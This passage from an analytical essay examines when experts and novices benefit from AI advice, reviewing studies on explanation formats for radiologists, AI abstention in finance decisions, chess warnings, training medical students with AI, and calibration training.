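| Accepts all right advice and no wrong advice | 97 | 0 | 99.7% |

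Someone who accepts all of the AI's advice gains 7 points. The expert in the second row gains only about half as much, despite being four times as likely to accept right advice as wrong advice, the same ratio as for the expert in the first section's example. By the condition for a gain, this expert would benefit even if they were three times as likely to accept wrong advice as right advice.

A novice who is right 60% of the time would also reach 97% by accepting all of the AI's advice, which would close the 30-point gap between novice and expert. If both could somehow reject the AI's wrong advice whenever their own answer was right, the expert would reach 99.7% and the novice 98.8%. The expert's extra knowledge would add only 0.9 points because the AI would already be right on almost all the questions the expert could answer.

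The expert can still improve on the AI, but only by overriding it selectively. When the two disagree, the AI is right 78% of the time, or odds of about 3.6 to 1. The expert should override it only if something about the case shifts the odds in the expert's favour by more than that factor. A general feeling of being right isn't enough, because the expert presumably felt that way on most of the 97 questions that they got wrong and the AI got right.

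#### Information that the AI lacks

The strongest reason to override a very accurate AI is having relevant information that it lacks. Suppose an AI is right 97% of the time overall, but in 5% of cases it lacks an important fact, such as a drug the patient takes, and is right in only half of those. It must then be right in about 99.5% of the remaining cases. An expert who recognises the 5%, relies on their own judgment there with 90% accuracy, and accepts the AI's answer everywhere else would be right 99% of the time, making a third as many errors as the AI alone.

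The expert can do this just by noticing that a relevant fact is missing, without finding a flaw in the AI's argument. Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County apparently did so when the risk tool had received incorrect data. With a chatbot, the expert can also supply the missing fact and ask again. A novice may have the same fact but not realise that it matters. One novice in the study by Ma and colleagues said he had given the agent only introductory information, and would have told it much more if he had known enough to have an opinion.

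#### Errors with unequal costs

The calculation also treats all errors as equally serious. By accepting all of the AI's advice, the expert avoids 97 of their own errors and takes on 27 of the AI's. This does more harm than good if the AI's errors are, on average, more than 3.6 times as serious as the expert's errors that are avoided. For example, if the expert's 97 errors were unnecessary biopsies and the AI's 27 were missed melanomas, a hospital would be right to reject this policy, even though accuracy would rise by 7 points.

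## Can presentation or training make up for missing knowledge?

Hospitals and companies can't quickly make their staff more knowledgeable, but they can change how an AI presents its advice and how they train staff to use it. People can become more accurate just by following a good AI more often, but a substitute for knowledge would help them accept more correct advice without also accepting more wrong advice.

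### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested different kinds of explanation on 101 US radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each radiologist read short descriptions of 20 patients, looked at their CT or MRI scans and typed in a diagnosis for each.

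The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to four groups. One group worked without AI. The other three saw advice from GPT-4 as a brief answer, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in the advice.

| Type of advice | AI accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Gave the AI's diagnosis when it was right | Gave the AI's diagnosis when it was wrong |
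| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brief answer | 75% | +5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses | 65% | +2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

(For the list, the AI's diagnosis is the first one. The ranges cover cases with correct and incorrect explanations.)

Only the gain with step-by-step reasoning was clearly more than chance. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that such reasoning helps physicians find and correct the AI's errors. The last column only partly supports this. Radiologists repeated a wrong diagnosis less often with the full reasoning than with the list of five, but about as often as with the brief answer, which showed almost no reasoning.

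Part of the advantage over the brief answer came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right on 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and on 15 when it didn't. If radiologists accepted the extra right diagnosis nine times out of ten, and would otherwise have missed it, that case would account for 4.5 of the 7.2 points between the two groups.

The researchers tried to separate the value of the explanation from the accuracy of the advice, with mixed results. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage in a statistical model that adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct. But it had no significant advantage on cases where the AI was either right in every format or wrong in every format. Participants' accuracy on these cases was 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the brief answer. Scores this high suggest that the AI was right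 on most of these cases, so they are a poor test of whether explanations help people catch errors.

The poor result for the list is surprising, because doctors use such lists to avoid settling on a diagnosis too early. In three of the seven cases where GPT-4's first diagnosis was wrong, the right diagnosis was further down the list, but radiologists usually gave the first one. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete and discourages people from considering anything else. However, GPT-4 made its mistakes on different cases in each format, and some of those cases may have been harder than others.

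#### General and specialised radiologists

Spitzer and colleagues also looked separately at 57 general radiologists and 66 with a subspecialty, such as brain imaging. They scored the general radiologists on all 20 cases and the specialists only on cases in their subspecialty. Step-by-step reasoning worked better than the list in both groups. Its advantage over the brief answer was borderline statistically significant among general radiologists (p = 0.0504). Compared with specialists without AI, those who saw the reasoning were 13.0 points more accurate and those who saw the brief answer were 7.9 points more accurate.

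Specialists evidently benefited despite knowing the field well. But the results can't show whether explanations are more useful to people who know less, because the two analyses used different sets of cases and at least 22 of the 101 participants were in both groups, since they could name several areas of expertise.

Mishra and colleagues cite *Non-Task Expert Physicians Benefit from Correct Explainable AI Advice When Reviewing X-rays* (Gaube and colleagues, 2023) to support the claim that showing an AI's intermediate reasoning or visual annotations mainly helps people with less expertise. However, the title refers to a benefit from correct advice, which people can get just by following the AI more often.

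### Why did explanations help less in dermatology?

In the dermatology experiment by Xu and colleagues, physicians improved less with reasons from a language model than with the prediction alone. One possible explanation is that these primary care physicians had only a photograph, and the features visible in a photograph of a rash may fit many diseases. The radiologists also had a short patient history, which GPT-4 could connect to the scan. In one case, a woman had a mass in an eye that had been blind for years and masses in her liver. GPT-4's explanation used these facts to support a diagnosis of eye melanoma that had spread, and a radiologist could check each step.

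How the researchers produced the explanations may also matter. In the radiology experiment, GPT-4 produced the diagnosis and the reasoning together, so asking it for more reasoning could also change the diagnosis. Xu and colleagues varied the explanation but kept the prediction the same, so their explanations couldn't make the advice more accurate.

The physicians' starting accuracy also differed greatly. In dermatology, their first diagnosis was usually wrong and the AI's was usually right, so any explanation that made them hesitate to follow the AI could have lowered their accuracy. The radiologists knew far more about their cases, and even without AI they were right on 77.6% of the cases where GPT-4's correctness didn't depend on the format.

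The two results may also conflict less than they seem to, because a true gain of two or three points would fit both. The dermatology data are compatible with a gain of up to 4.4 points from adding reasons to the prediction, and the radiology data with a gain of 0.3 to 14.2 points from step-by-step reasoning compared with a brief answer.

### When two verdicts look like confirmation

In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, explanations and separate verdicts for the photographs and specifications made people follow both right and wrong advice more often. The researchers also compared cases where the separate verdicts agreed with cases where they disagreed. The table combines participants who saw explanations with those who didn't.

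| Car and display | Accepted right advice | Rejected wrong advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verdicts agree, hidden | 70.8% | 37.5% |
| Verdicts agree, shown | 80.0% | 25.0% |
| Verdicts disagree, hidden | 68.8% | 46.2% |
| Verdicts disagree, shown | 69.4% | 46.7% |

The separate verdicts changed people's decisions only when the two agreed. People seem to have taken agreement as confirmation, but the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI's overall verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the separate verdicts agreed. Both verdicts also came from the same model, GPT-5.1, so they were less independent than they looked.

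In ordinary use, agreement between the verdicts might mean the AI is more likely to be right, and it would then make sense to follow it more often. Disagreement might be a useful warning, but people in the experiment didn't treat it as one. The interface didn't tell them what disagreement meant, and they couldn't learn this from experience because they never found out whether their decisions were right.

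Prior domain knowledge may have helped, although the display didn't. Participants who scored higher on a questionnaire about their car expertise were more likely to reject wrong advice. Each standard deviation increase in score was associated with about 18% higher odds of rejecting it, but these participants may have been more resistant to advice in general.

### An AI that sometimes withholds advice

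An AI can also withhold advice on questions it is likely to get wrong. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested how people respond to such a system. They analysed data from 455 online participants who made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card or planning for retirement. Each question had four or five options, two of them good and the rest clearly worse.

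In half of the conditions, the AI advised on every decision. In the other half, it withheld advice on two of the third to sixth decisions and displayed "No advice available." The researchers told these participants that the AI would advise when it judged its input useful, but they actually chose the two decisions at random. On the last two decisions, the AI always recommended a good option that the participant hadn't chosen.

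The researchers counted the 115 people with the highest self-rated financial skill as experts.

| | AI always advised | AI sometimes withheld advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-rated experts who accepted the advice | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else who accepted the advice | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The difference between the groups' responses was statistically significant, although the small drop among non-experts could be due to chance. Switching didn't always improve the answer, since some participants had already chosen the other good option. But experts' acceptance also rose when their first answer was wrong. In an exploratory analysis, withholding advice improved the accuracy of experts' final answers relative to non-experts'.

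Experts under-relied less, but the AI never gave wrong advice, so the experiment doesn't show that they became better at judging advice. They might also have accepted more wrong advice if the AI had given any. The effect appeared when the researchers grouped participants by how they rated their own knowledge, but not when they grouped them by the accuracy of their first answers.

#### Did a break from advice make the difference?

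When the AI advised every time, experts became less willing to accept its advice as the experiment went on. Among experts whose first answer was wrong, acceptance fell from 56.7% to 41.4%. When the AI sometimes withheld advice, acceptance rose slightly, from 60.6% to 67.2%. Wolczynski and colleagues argue that experts get tired of repeatedly comparing advice with their own judgment, and that an occasional break prevents this.

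Experts who had a break reported less mental effort, at 2.1 on a five-point scale compared with 2.6. However, in the researchers' model, this reduction accounts for only about 2.3 points of the 15-percentage-point difference in acceptance. Constant advice may also have annoyed experts because some of it was useless. During what would have been the two breaks, the AI that always advised told people to choose the other good option even when their own choice was equally good. But the researchers found no sign that experts who met more disagreement became less receptive, which is some evidence against this explanation.

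A real system would withhold advice when it was unsure, which should help novices avoid some wrong advice. The novice in the first section is right 60% of the time and switches to the AI's answer in 80% of disagreements. With advice from an AI that is right on 80 of 100 questions, this novice gains 16 correct answers. If the AI withholds advice on 20 questions where it would be right only half the time, it is right on 70 of the remaining 80, and the novice gains 17.6 correct answers, assuming the novice is equally accurate on all questions. But if the novice also became less willing to switch, by the same proportion as the non-experts in the experiment, the gain would be only 16.3.

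### Warnings for chess players

A warning gives people even less to copy, because it shows where to be careful but not what to do. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues compared warnings with recommended moves among about 300 chess players from 55 countries, including 36 with master titles. In some full games, the AI either revealed the best move at certain critical moments or only marked the position as important. In others, the players had no help.

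Recommended moves and warnings that a position was critical both improved play. For expert players, warnings provided over 70% of the benefit of recommended moves, while weaker players benefited less from warnings and often needed more explicit help. This difference would make sense if experts' main problem is failing to notice that a position is critical. A weaker player who knows that the position is critical may still be unable to find the right move.

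After being given a recommended move, players made more mistakes and took longer on the moves that followed, whereas after a warning they played better. Poulidis and colleagues think the recommendations reduced players' effort and left them less prepared for what came next. A player who copies a move without understanding its purpose may also reach a position they don't know how to handle.

The AI's chess advice was extremely accurate, so the experiment didn't test whether players could reject a bad move. A false warning would probably do less harm than a bad recommendation, since it would mostly waste time. But a player who relied on warnings might pay too little attention when none appeared.

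### Learning from an AI before using it

Training could give people some of the knowledge they lack. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive AI Can Support Human Learning while Preserving Error Diversity*, tested this with 336 medical students at a Chinese teaching hospital with no experience reading scans. After a one-hour lecture on lung disease, the students attended a 25-minute workshop on ten real cases. They then judged whether growths in the lungs of 30 other patients were cancerous.

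The researchers randomly varied whether students saw the AI's analysis during the workshop, the 30 test cases, both or neither. The AI highlighted the growth, listed measurements such as its size and density, and gave a probability of cancer. Its prediction was right on 25 of the 30 test cases. The correct answers came from tissue samples or, for harmless growths, three years of follow-up.

| | No AI during the test | AI during the test |
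| --- | --- | --- |
| Workshop without AI | 68% | 75% |
| Workshop with AI | 71% | 81% |

The students were right 81% of the time, which is within the range of 78% to 93% that the researchers estimate for experienced radiologists on similar scans. But the AI alone was right 83% of the time, so the students would have done slightly better by copying it.

Students who had attended the workshop with AI rejected the AI's correct predictions less often than those who hadn't (16% of the time, compared with 23%), but rejected its wrong predictions about equally often (65%, compared with 67%). The workshop therefore reduced under-reliance without a measurable increase in over-reliance, unlike the richer displays in the used-car experiment. The AI got only five cases wrong, though, so the result may depend on those particular scans.

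If students reacted the same way to an AI that was right half the time, those using it would be right 74.5% of the time with the workshop and 72% without it. That 2.5-point gap is close to the 3 points the workshop added for students tested without AI, so the workshop may have helped mainly by teaching students to read scans. Students didn't record an answer before seeing the AI's prediction, so the experiment can't separate better diagnosis from better use of advice.

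The kinds of mistakes students made also changed, which average accuracy does not show. Compared with students who never saw the AI, those who saw it only during the test raised fewer false alarms, but their cancer detection rate was 9 percentage points lower. The rate was about 5 points higher for those who saw it in both the workshop and the test, though that difference could be due to chance.

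#### What remains when the AI is gone

In a second experiment with 240 other students, He and colleagues tested whether people also learn from an AI while using it. Students who had the AI's help on the first 15 scans but not on the last 15 were right on 88% of those last scans, compared with 78% for students who had never seen the AI. Another group had seen only the highlighted growth and the probability of cancer during the workshop. They were right 82% of the time without help during the test.

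The chess players did worse after the AI stopped helping, while these students did better. He and colleagues suggest that people learn from an AI when they have to think about what it shows them. The students had to combine the scan with the AI's analysis to reach a diagnosis, whereas the chess players could just play the recommended move. The difference could also come from the tasks, since one scan doesn't affect the next, but every chess move changes the position.

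### Teaching people how often they are wrong

Caplin and colleagues found that people with better calibration gained more from AI advice, but they didn't try to improve people's calibration. In *Are You Really Sure?*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) asked online participants to judge people's incomes from short profiles and tried three ways to make participants' confidence more accurate. One group thought of reasons their answer might be wrong, another bet coins on each answer, and a third received feedback on their accuracy and confidence over 20 practice questions.

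Among 241 people working without AI, thinking of reasons and receiving feedback both improved calibration, while betting made no clear difference. Thinking of reasons was also more tiring. Participants who received no training rated their confidence as more appropriate than participants in the reasons and feedback groups did, although it was less accurate. People who need calibration training may therefore not realise it.

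The researchers then tested feedback with 117 people who got advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time and displayed its confidence. People who had received the feedback under-relied on the AI less and gave more accurate final answers. Over-reliance didn't change significantly.

This improvement could have come mainly from learning the task or thinking more carefully, rather than from using advice better. The feedback group was already more accurate before seeing any advice, at 78%. People who start with more right answers have fewer opportunities to reject right advice, so the researchers' measure of under-reliance would fall even if people used advice no better. When people initially disagreed with the AI, the groups didn't differ significantly in how often they switched or how often their final answer was right.

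The feedback made people who disagreed with the AI more likely to side with whichever of the two was more confident. They made fewer errors when the AI was confident and right or unsure and wrong, but more errors when its confidence was misleading. Calibration training therefore works best if the AI's confidence is also accurate.

#### Can people learn calibration from an AI?

*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) tested whether people can improve their calibration just by watching an AI express uncertainty. Three hundred online novices estimated how likely each white blood cell was to be of a type that can indicate cancer. They judged 100 cells with feedback on the correct answers, then another 100 with an AI's prediction after each judgment. Finally, they took a test without feedback or AI.

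The AI was right about 94% of the time. Some participants saw its original probabilities, which understated its accuracy. Others saw corrected probabilities, most of them close to 0% or 100%, and others saw only the predicted cell type.

Only the overly cautious probabilities improved calibration. At the start, participants were right about 70% of the time, yet almost half of their answers were at most 10% or at least 90%. Those who saw the cautious AI learned to give fewer extreme answers, and their average calibration error fell by about a third. Their accuracy rose by 3.8 percentage points, but the other groups improved by about 3 points, and the differences between groups could be due to chance.

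Participants who saw the cautious AI seem to have become less certain about everything, without learning which cells were difficult. The experiment didn't test whether this improved their use of advice, because they took the final test without the AI.

For a novice using such an accurate AI, being less certain overall may be enough, because the AI will be right in most disagreements.

However, overly cautious probabilities could make the AI seem less accurate than it is while people are using it. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* cites earlier work by Vodrahalli and colleagues in which people trusted the AI more when it displayed more extreme probabilities, and so made more accurate decisions. The same system may therefore need to display probabilities differently when teaching people than when advising them.
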